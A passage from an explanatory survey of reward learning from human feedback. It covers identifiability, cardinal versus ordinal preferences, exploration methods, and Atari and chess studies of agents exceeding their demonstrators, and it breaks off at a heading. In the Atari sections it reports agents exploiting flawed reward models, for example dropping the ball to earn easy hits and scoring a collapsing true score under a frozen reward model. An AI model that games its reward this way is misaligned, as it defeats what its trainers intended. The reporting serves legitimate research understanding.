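Volume measures how much uncertainty remains, but an agent also needs to know which situations the uncertainty concerns. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the reward in each situation and how uncertain that estimate is. They used a separate formula for each form of feedback to calculate how probable the feedback is under a given reward function, and trained the network to find rewards that make all the feedback probable. One form was stops, in which a supervisor halts the agent. The formula for stops assumes that she is more likely to do this the further the agent's recent actions have fallen short of the best ones.

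One experiment mapped the rewards learned in a 10-by-10 grid from two demonstrations, 256 comparisons or 128 ratings, all simulated. Demonstrations left little uncertainty along the demonstrated paths but a lot across large areas elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but sometimes gave a high reward to squares that agents merely passed through often. Ratings reliably identified the goal but revealed little about the squares around it. Stops identified squares to avoid but gave little guidance on where to go instead.

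A reward function learned from all the feedback together came close to the true one, partly because there was more feedback to learn from. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total number of pieces of feedback, a single well-chosen form often beat a mixture on the grids. On three control tasks, including balancing a pole, mixtures consistently matched or beat the best single form.

They also tested what happens when feedback contains more errors than the model assumes. On two of the grids, an agent that learned from all four forms of feedback kept at least 90 percent of its performance when the errors were in the comparisons, ratings or stops. When the errors were in the demonstrations, it kept only 38 percent on one grid and 50 percent on the other. The model assumed that the demonstrator was nearly always right, so each bad demonstration led to many false conclusions.

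### What unlimited feedback leaves open

A reward function is partially identifiable if even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set of candidates. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out these sets for several kinds of feedback, assuming a fixed environment and people whose behaviour fits the model exactly. In the table, "typical errors" are errors that become rarer the more reward they lose, as in the formula with $\beta$, and $\beta$ is known.

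| Unlimited data | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Everything that doesn't affect which actions are best |
| A demonstrator's choices in every situation, with typical errors | Potential-based rewards, and how an action's reward is split among its possible outcomes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential-based rewards, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
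| Comparisons of segments, with typical errors | Only rewards for steps that are impossible in this environment |
| Comparisons of segments, without errors | At least the scale of the rewards; in some environments, everything except their order and their signs |

Potential-based rewards remain uncertain because they cancel out along a trajectory. If one step always follows another and the two together earn 3, even exact returns can't show whether they earn 3 and 0 or 0 and 3. The split doesn't matter for choosing a policy.

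Demonstrations don't show how reward is split among an action's possible outcomes, which can matter when the odds change. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 10 average 5, and so do rewards of 5 and 5, so a demonstrator would behave the same way in both cases. If the robot moves to a place where the first outcome happens 90 percent of the time, the action is worth 1 on average under the first reward function and still 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the odds change for enough actions, demonstrations put essentially no limits on what the learned reward function does in the new environment. Comparisons avoid this particular problem because the person sees which outcome happened.

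For an agent that stays in the same environment, most kinds of feedback in the table reveal enough to find the best policy. The exception is error-free comparisons when chance affects the outcomes.

Comparisons reveal more when people make errors. With $\beta = 1$, someone who picks the first segment 73 percent of the time must see its return as higher by 1, while someone who always picks it reveals only that it is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the errors. In practice, most datasets contain each pair only once, and people also make errors for reasons unrelated to the difference in return.

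### Telling goals from mistakes

These results assume that researchers know how a person's goal leads to her behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered what an observer could learn without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour.

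Suppose a taxi driver regularly takes a slow route. She may want to arrive quickly but be bad at choosing routes, or she may like this one. She may even want the opposite of what she achieves and always choose the worst way to get it. All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly. Watching her in more cities wouldn't show which is right, because any complete set of observations would fit some version of each explanation.

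Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot identify the driver's goal by choosing the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. A realistic explanation needs a long program because it must describe human biases. The explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does needs little more than a description of her behaviour. The explanation that reverses both her goal and her planning is about as long as the realistic one, because it only adds two minus signs. The argument is only partly formal, since program length depends on the programming language.

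The problem also affects preferences. In the formula by Jeon and colleagues, reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $R$ leaves every probability unchanged, so someone who picks the better clip looks the same as someone with the opposite goal who picks the worse one. Researchers avoid this by assuming that $\beta$ is positive. This is safe when people are judging whether a table is clean, but it isn't learned from the data. It also doesn't correct for systematic mistakes, such as the false belief that a robot leaving a grid on the left will come back on the right.

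### How much better is the better option?

Some decisions depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose action A always leads to an outcome worth 1, while action B leads to an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to one worth 0. B is worth 4 on average, but if people compare one outcome of each action, they prefer A's 60 percent of the time. A reward model that takes only the action as input would give A a return 0.41 higher than B, because $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. An agent trained on that model would always choose A, and more comparisons would only make the 0.41 estimate more precise.

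A reward model given the outcomes can learn that the 10 is better than the 1 and the 1 better than the 0. But values of 2, 1 and 0 would fit the same order, and B would then average only 0.8. In principle, the rate of people's errors could reveal the true values. With $\beta = 1$, a person would wrongly choose the 1 over the 10 about once in 8,100 comparisons. If the better outcome were worth 8 instead of 10, this would happen about once in 1,100. But if people also pressed the wrong key now and then, those mistakes would hide the difference.

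People could also choose between gambles, such as a certain return of 1 and a 40 percent chance of 10. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited error-free choices of this kind determine the relative size of the differences between returns. However, people would then have to weigh probabilities instead of judging what they see.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that language models need cardinal feedback, which measures how much better one answer is than another, as well as ordinal feedback, which only ranks the answers. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although most people would consider the medical correction far more important.

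No algorithm that uses only ordinal data, which show which answer is better but not by how much, can always find the model a developer prefers. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree on which answers are better but disagree on which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because their comparisons are identical, the algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

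This proof treats the result of each comparison as fixed, whereas the Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often people choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum argue that these frequencies can still fail to show how much a difference matters. People would almost always choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with an obvious typo, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the frequencies would be nearly the same even though the second difference matters much more.

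The main argument against asking for numbers is that people's numbers are poorly calibrated. In the example with A and B, suppose someone gives one star to the outcome worth 0, two stars to the outcome worth 1 and five stars to the outcome worth 10. B then averages 2.6 stars and A gets 2, so the agent correctly chooses B. If she gives the best outcome only three stars, B averages 1.8 and the agent chooses A. Ratings also depend on the order in which people see the examples.

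Whitfill and Slocum tried to reduce this problem by asking how much people would pay to replace one answer with another. As with a slider, people judge the difference between two answers, but they use a familiar scale on which 5 dollars is five times 1 dollar. Five people made more than 25,000 judgements and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. They never paid, so the amounts may not match what they would give up. To make the amounts comparable across people, the researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how freely people name large sums, but also any real differences in how much they care.

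In the most direct test, labellers judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. A method that used the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for a method that used only the choices. The two methods disagreed in just 48 cases. The higher rate is good evidence that the amounts contained more information than error, because both methods were checked against the labellers' overall judgement.

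Whitfill and Slocum then trained a language model both ways. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the version trained on amounts won 5.9 percent of the time and the version trained on choices won 3.8 percent. On new pairs of answers, the two versions favoured the better answer about equally often, but the version trained on amounts did better on pairs where people would pay more and worse on pairs that differed only in style.

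## Which feedback helps an agent explore

A person who gives preferences or scalar rewards can judge only what the agent has already done. If a robot never gets near a door handle, no clip will show it opening the door, so the person can't prefer or reward that behavior. A demonstration shows the agent how to get there, because it records the situations along the way and the actions that lead to them.

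This matters more when the agent rarely stumbles on good behaviour. In Pong, random play sometimes hits the ball, so people soon have something to prefer. But suppose a game requires ten correct moves in a row, and only one of the 18 Atari actions works each time. Random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts, and until then people could only compare one failure with another.

People can reduce the problem by preferring the better of two failed attempts, as the contractors did in Enduro when they gave agents credit for nearly overtaking. Trainers who score single steps can also reward partial progress, which probably helped TAMER agents learn quickly at first. But the agent still has to make some progress by itself, and the person has to recognise it.

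### Nine Atari games

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. They included Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents rarely do well in these games without demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring any points. An expert game tester recorded three to nine demonstrations for each game, totaling about 12 to 84 minutes of play.

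The agent learned to estimate the value of every action. It first trained on the recordings alone, which pushed the estimated value of the tester's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. The agent then played, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips to train the first reward model. Each clip lasted 25 steps (1.7 seconds). After more training on the recordings, the agent practised for 50 million steps, and the annotator compared new clips after every 100,000 steps. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The recordings stayed in the agent's memory throughout, so it kept imitating them.

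The researchers compared this combination with imitation alone and with preferences alone. In a fourth version, a program also paired each early clip with a random clip from the recordings and marked the recorded one as better, which produced 1,000 extra comparisons without human work. In most experiments, a program that knew the score also made the ordinary comparisons.

The table shows average scores for the tester and for agents trained with 6,800 comparisons.

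| Game | Tester | Preferences alone | Both, with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from extra comparisons | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
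| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Many pairs of clips from these games contained no points at all, so the program comparing them recorded a tie and the reward model learned very little. Adding demonstrations helped greatly in both games, and in Hero and Qbert. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one playthrough, was enough for a clear improvement, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

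Agents that learned from both demonstrations and preferences also did better than agents that only imitated demonstrations in every game except Private Eye, where preferences seriously hurt performance unless the program added its automatic labels.

In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse, because the tester drove poorly and the agent kept copying him. In Breakout, the best players dig a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The tester never did this, so the automatic labels trained the reward model to rate weaker play higher. Phasing out imitation during training raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Every version of the agent did badly in Seaquest because it never learned to bring its submarine up for air. Staying underwater gave it more time to shoot enemies, which outweighed a small penalty for ending the game.

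Ibarz and colleagues describe the agent's play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, but they compared it with only one tester, who never finished ahead in his recorded Pong games.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At the study's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the full schedule of comparisons takes about nine hours, while the longest set of demonstrations took less than an hour and a half to record, not counting the time the tester had spent getting good at the games. Demonstrations were also fragile. The researchers had blacked out the score on the screen, and a slight misalignment between the blacked-out area in the recordings and in the agent's view reduced scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

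### When people tried to reward exploration

In further runs, contractors made the comparisons instead of the program, and the agents had demonstrations but no automatic labels. People can recognise progress before it earns any points, which might help in the hard games, and the contractors did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But this preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent kept repeating some fruitless behaviour. A demonstration gives steadier guidance because it shows the route all the way to the end.

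In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

Human comparisons worked clearly worse than the program's in these three games, better in Beamrider, and about equally well in most of the others. Part of the difference is due to the contractors mislabelling 5 to 10 percent of pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Each game had only one run with human comparisons, so small differences are weak evidence.

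### Frozen reward models

Exploration also affects how long a reward model remains reliable. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the actual score collapsed while the reward model predicted higher and higher rewards.

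This is probably because a new agent explores differently and reaches situations where nobody has corrected the reward model. When people keep comparing clips during training, they see a loophole as soon as the agent starts to use it often. Agents sometimes exploited the reward model in those runs too, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but only temporarily.

### Exploring before the first comparison

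The 2018 agents explored crudely. After the first 100,000 steps, they took a random action 1 percent of the time and otherwise the one with the highest estimated value. This rule partly explains the failures of agents trained on preferences alone. The learning algorithm also mattered. On Qbert, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues had used a year earlier scored 13,000 with 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations, almost as much as the 2018 algorithm scored with demonstrations. Researchers have since developed exploration methods specifically for learning from preferences.

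Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, started from the problem that an untrained agent moves at random, so its clips look much alike and are hard to judge. They therefore let the agent explore by itself before asking anyone for feedback. During this phase its reward for reaching situation $s$ is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th most similar situation among those it has already visited. If the distance between them is 2, the reward is 0.7. If it is 0.1, the reward is −2.3. The agent therefore learns to keep reaching situations unlike its earlier ones, and people can then compare clips of varied and more coherent movement.

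PEBBLE also reuses all of the agent's past experience, recalculating the rewards for it whenever the reward model changes. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot and 1,400 comparisons, this reuse greatly improved performance, and the exploration phase improved it further. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent that used the same algorithm but learned from the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did worse than an agent trained on the true reward with that method's algorithm, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Adding the exploration phase to the older method helped on two of the three tasks, which is good evidence that exploration caused part of PEBBLE's gain.

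A program made the comparisons in those tests. When the researchers made the comparisons themselves, Hopper learned a backflip from 50, whereas the 2017 study had used 900. The two studies used different learning algorithms, so the difference can't be attributed to exploration alone.

An agent that moves in varied ways can still fail at a task that requires a long sequence of correct steps. In *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested PEBBLE on a task in which a four-legged robot has to learn to walk and then find its way to a target in a maze. PEBBLE never reached the target.

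Wang and colleagues' own method, LOPE, did learn the task. It keeps the eight best trajectories the agent has produced so far and pulls the policy towards the places they visited, in effect using the agent's best attempts as demonstrations. In a smaller test, where an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure, the agent never found the treasure without this pull.

However, the comparison with PEBBLE gave LOPE an advantage. LOPE also received a reward from the environment for reaching the target, and its simulated annotator preferred trajectories that passed preset points along the route, such as the corners of the maze. A person would have to know the route to give the same feedback. Annotation could also take a lot of work, because each new trajectory has to be compared with all eight stored ones, which adds up to 80 comparisons for every ten attempts.

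### Going where the reward models disagree

When several reward models learn from the same comparisons, their predictions tend to differ more on behaviour nobody has judged than on familiar behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used these differences to choose which clips people compared, with mixed results. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice and dropped the method, while Lee and colleagues found that it helped with a four-legged robot but not with two simpler ones. Another limitation is that the method only shows people what the agent has already done.

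Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead used disagreement to decide where the agent should go. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models and gives the agent

$$r^{\text{total}} = \text{mean}(\hat r_1, \hat r_2, \hat r_3) + b_t \cdot \text{std}(\hat r_1, \hat r_2, \hat r_3),$$

where std is the standard deviation and $b_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. If the models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for an action, the average is 0.5 and the bonus is about 0.012. If all three predict 0.5, there is no bonus. The agent thus prefers the uncertain action when two actions look about equally good, and people then get to judge what it did.

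RUNE learned simulated robot-arm tasks with less practice than three methods that reward the agent for new or unpredictable situations regardless of human preferences. It also often did better with few comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons on a button-pressing task, it raised the average success rate of an older algorithm from 35 to 51 percent. With 500 comparisons on a door-closing task, it raised PEBBLE's rate from 80 to 100 percent. But each figure averages only five runs, and four perfect runs and one complete failure would match the reported spread for the 80 percent. A program that never made mistakes supplied all the comparisons.

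Relying on disagreement can also miss whole kinds of behaviour if a single agent produces all the clips. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found in *PB²* that existing methods can settle on a mediocre policy that satisfies only some of what people want. They instead trained a varied population of agents, so the clips covered more kinds of behaviour and differed more clearly, which made them easier to compare. Existing methods got much worse when simulated evaluators made mistakes on similar trajectories, while the population was considerably more robust.

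Other recent work combines choosing clips with choosing where to explore. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips with clearly different movements and steers the agent towards the kinds of situations people have preferred. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) explores partly at random, which takes less computation than searching for the most promising uncertain policy. It also chooses comparisons in batches so that several people can answer at once. *UBP2* (June 2026) plans ahead using its uncertainty about the reward, the effects of actions and long-term value. In most tests it succeeded earlier than methods that ignore this uncertainty.

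### How much practice demonstrations save

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) puts a number on the benefit of demonstrations. The agent first clones the demonstrator to get a policy $\pi_{\text{BC}}$. It then practises in the environment to maximise

$$V(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BC}}),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's choices differ from the cloned policy's over a trajectory, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The argument for why this saves practice has three steps.

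1. With $N$ demonstrations, the divergence between the demonstrator and the cloned policy shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.
2. The agent could always choose to act like the demonstrator, so the penalty costs it at most $\lambda$ times that divergence. With more demonstrations, $\lambda$ can therefore grow in proportion to $N$ at no extra cost.
3. A stronger penalty leaves the agent fewer policies worth trying, and the amount of practice it needs falls in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

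If the agent may fall short of the best possible return by $\varepsilon$, the number of practice trajectories it needs is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the task. Without demonstrations it is $1/\varepsilon^2$. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore reduce the bound to a tenth.

The same rate holds when the reward comes from preferences. The cloned policy produces the trajectories, so people compare sensible behaviour from the start. This result requires enough demonstrations and comparisons, and a demonstrator who is close to optimal. The Enduro tester was not close to optimal, and pulling the agent towards his driving harmed its performance.

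*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, calculates a region around the cloned policy that almost certainly contains the demonstrator's policy, and tries only policies inside it. The region's radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. BRIDGE has people compare the policies in this region whose differences are most uncertain.

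They measure regret, the total amount by which the policies tried in $T$ rounds fall short of the best one, and prove that

$$R_T \le \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{T\log\!\left(1+\tfrac{T}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of rounds, this approaches zero as $n$ grows. The quantity $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest step the demonstrator ever takes. If it is tiny, many demonstrations may be necessary before that step appears in the data at all.

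In four simulated environments, BRIDGE had lower regret than cloning alone and than preferences alone. Its performance depended on the radius of the search region, since a large region hardly narrowed the search and a very small one could exclude the best policy. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, which avoids this conflict. In a game like Breakout, a tight region around the tester's play would rule out the tunnel.

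### Adding new comparisons to old ones

Many projects start with a stored set of comparisons instead of demonstrations. An agent can also learn something about where to explore from these comparisons, but how much depends on the rater who made them. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe a rater by two numbers, the rationality coefficient and a measure of how closely the rater's idea of the reward matches the true one.

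The PSPL algorithm uses the stored comparisons to estimate how probable different reward functions and environment dynamics are. In each round it draws two guesses at random according to these probabilities, computes the best policy for each, and runs both policies. The rater then chooses the better trajectory. When the guesses lead to different behaviour, this choice helps decide between them. The two policies become more similar as the guesses converge.

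With $K$ rounds, the bound on the final policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. It also falls exponentially towards zero as the set of stored comparisons grows and the rater approaches an expert. In tests on Mountain Car and a simple river-crossing task called RiverSwim, stored comparisons from better raters reduced the shortfall substantially, and a large set from a mediocre rater also helped. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly concludes that, for single decisions, old comparisons are most useful when the algorithm models the rater's competence.

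### Answers a language model never gives

For language models, the equivalent of an unexplored room is an answer that the model practically never writes. Developers usually train a model on human-written answers first and on preferences afterwards, with a penalty for moving too far from this starting model. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

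$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $a$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, $\lambda$ is again the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the starting model gives an excellent answer 1 percent of the time and an ordinary one otherwise, with rewards of 1 and 0 respectively. With $\lambda = 0.5$, training raises the excellent answer's share to about 7 percent. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it rises to more than 99 percent. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

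In practice $\lambda$ is small. The best values for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, were about 0.01 to 0.02. At these values the formula would allow even very rare answers to become common, but finding out that they are good is harder. If the starting model writes an answer once in a million attempts, people comparing a few thousand pairs will almost certainly never see it, and the reward model has to estimate its value from other answers. A person can solve this directly by writing that answer as a demonstration, just as the tester did by fetching the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

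The problem is worse when training uses only a fixed set of comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that good answers missing from the set then provide no training signal. The paper cites a proof by Song and colleagues that methods like DPO need data covering the whole range of answers to be sure of reaching the best policy, while methods that generate new answers during training can manage with partial coverage. This fits experiments in which methods that generate new answers did better when the comparisons lacked variety.

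Generating new answers helps only if people compare informative pairs. Li and Yan analysed an existing algorithm that favours answers whose reward, relative to a fixed reference answer, is still uncertain. In their example, the reference answer is good and two others are bad. If the first comparison is between the two bad answers, both remain uncertain relative to the good one, so the algorithm keeps comparing them with each other, which reveals nothing about the good one. When the highest possible reward is ten times $\lambda$, there is at least a 16 percent chance that the algorithm is still stuck after 11,000 comparisons.

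Comparing each new answer with one from the starting model avoids this problem but can create another. If the starting model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, and people's choices don't show which of several good answers is best. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, so the answer to beat improves along with the model. They proved that this avoids the exponentially long delays, though only for a single prompt with a limited list of possible answers. Such deliberate exploration may not always be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that following the current best estimate can also be efficient.

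## How good an agent can become under each form of feedback

A policy that copies its demonstrator perfectly earns the same expected return as the demonstrator. An agent trained on a person's judgements can outperform that person, as long as she can still tell which of its attempts are better. When two attempts look equally good to her, her feedback doesn't train the agent to prefer the better one. If the worse attempt looks better to her, training pushes the agent towards it.

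The rule that demonstrations limit an agent to human level and preferences do not is a common simplification among researchers, and it has exceptions in both directions. The Atari agents that outperformed their human tester fit the rule.

### Judging and doing

Leike and colleagues base their case for reward models on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, writing an excellent research paper takes expertise and hard work, but reviewers routinely assess papers they could not have written.

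They compare this to a belief in computer science that solving some problems is much harder than checking their solutions. One candidate is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route takes a single pass along it, while finding one can take exponential time with known methods. The analogy is loose, because a person can't judge an essay as reliably as one can check a route.

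Leike and colleagues also name exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer takes as much knowledge as giving it. They argue that judging becomes easier again if the agent must also explain its answer, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one. Other outcomes are hard for anyone to judge unaided, such as machine code, or the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, which appear late.

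The argument also depends on who has to work out which actions lead to good outcomes (the credit assignment problem). When a person judges only outcomes, the agent does this by trial and error. A demonstrator has to know the answer already, and so does a trainer who scores each action by its long-run value. Leike and colleagues therefore expect that following demonstrations or these scores will not usually lead to strongly superhuman performance.

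Their paper mentions a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no human would have recommended but turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A trainer scoring moves one by one would probably have given this move a low score, while a trainer judging only finished games would have recorded a win.

### Copies that outplay their demonstrators

Datasets of demonstrations often come from many people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that plain copying cannot beat the best of them. Suppose that $k$ people with policies $f_1, \ldots, f_k$ contribute equally to the data in every situation. A perfect copy then gives each action the average of their probabilities,

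$$\bar f(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a \mid o),$$

so its expected reward is the average of theirs. An average cannot exceed its largest member.

A small change in how the policy chooses its actions removes this limit. Language models and similar policies have a temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, the policy draws actions with the probabilities it has learned. Near 0, it almost always takes the most probable action.

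Suppose three chess players each find the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and otherwise make a blunder, which is different for each player. In their combined data, the best move has a probability of 40 percent and each blunder 20 percent. An agent trained to imitate them plays the best move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1, as they do, but nearly every time at a temperature near 0, which amounts to a majority vote. If the players all made the same blunder, it would have a probability of 60 percent, and the agent at a temperature near 0 would play it nearly every time, doing worse than any of them.

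Zhang and colleagues tested this on records of human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained models to predict the next move, using only games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models saw neither the board nor the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

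At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93 percent. Most of the gain came from a few positions, which is what we would expect if weaker players mostly play reasonably but lose through occasional blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, moves varied less in these players' games than in the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one. They also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

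### Inferring what the demonstrator intended

A demonstrator may know what a good performance looks like but be unable to produce one. An algorithm that infers what the demonstrator intended can then do better than the demonstration. The best-known examples are radio-controlled helicopters at Stanford University. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) used a pilot's flights to find a reward function and a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. Reinforcement learning then produced the first autonomous flips and rolls of their kind on a real helicopter.

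For harder stunts, the group had the pilot repeat each manoeuvre several times. The flights varied slightly, and none exactly matched the path the pilot intended. The algorithm in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008) estimated that path from all the attempts and learned how the helicopter behaves along it. In every case, the helicopter flew better than the pilot had in the demonstrations. New Atlas, a technology magazine, reported that the researchers had first tried to program the manoeuvres by hand, which worked for simple flips and rolls but failed for complex stunts.

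Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) later extended the method to chaos, a manoeuvre many consider the hardest in aerobatics, although the pilot had demonstrated only flips in place. The helicopters therefore needed much more than copied control movements, including a model of their physics and an algorithm to plan with it, but the target was still what the pilot intended.

### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

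Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so an agent trained on poor demonstrations will also perform poorly. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead looks for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

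Suppose a robot's three demonstrations cover 10, 20 and 30 metres, and a person ranks the longer ones higher. A reward for moving forward explains this ranking and also gives a 100-metre run a higher return than any demonstration. An agent that maximises this reward can therefore go beyond the 30 metres it would reach by copying the best demonstration.

T-REX trains its reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of shorter clips from the ranked demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then optimises a policy for the predicted reward, without further feedback. For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents and ranked them by their true scores. The table compares the best demonstration with T-REX and two imitation methods: a form of cloning that infers the missing actions, and adversarial imitation.

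| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four it more than doubled the score. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would have done somewhat worse. The demonstrations were also deliberately weak, which left plenty of room for improvement.

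Extrapolation can also go wrong. In Hero, the learned reward led to a score of zero. In Pong, the reward model ended up giving higher reward to long games than to winning ones. The Qbert score was partly luck. The learned reward predicted the true score poorly, but the agent happened to find a repeatable trick, absent from all the demonstrations, of luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

When trained on demonstrations by novice human players, ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. In another test, online workers compared videos of the original Atari demonstrations. Even with six answers combined per pair, their rankings were right for only 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

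The rankings are a form of preference, so T-REX is evidence that preferences can help an agent outperform the demonstrations being ranked. Sometimes the ranking doesn't require human judgement. On simulated robots, Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later ones were better. Most of the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on the true ranking.

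### When people judge better than they write

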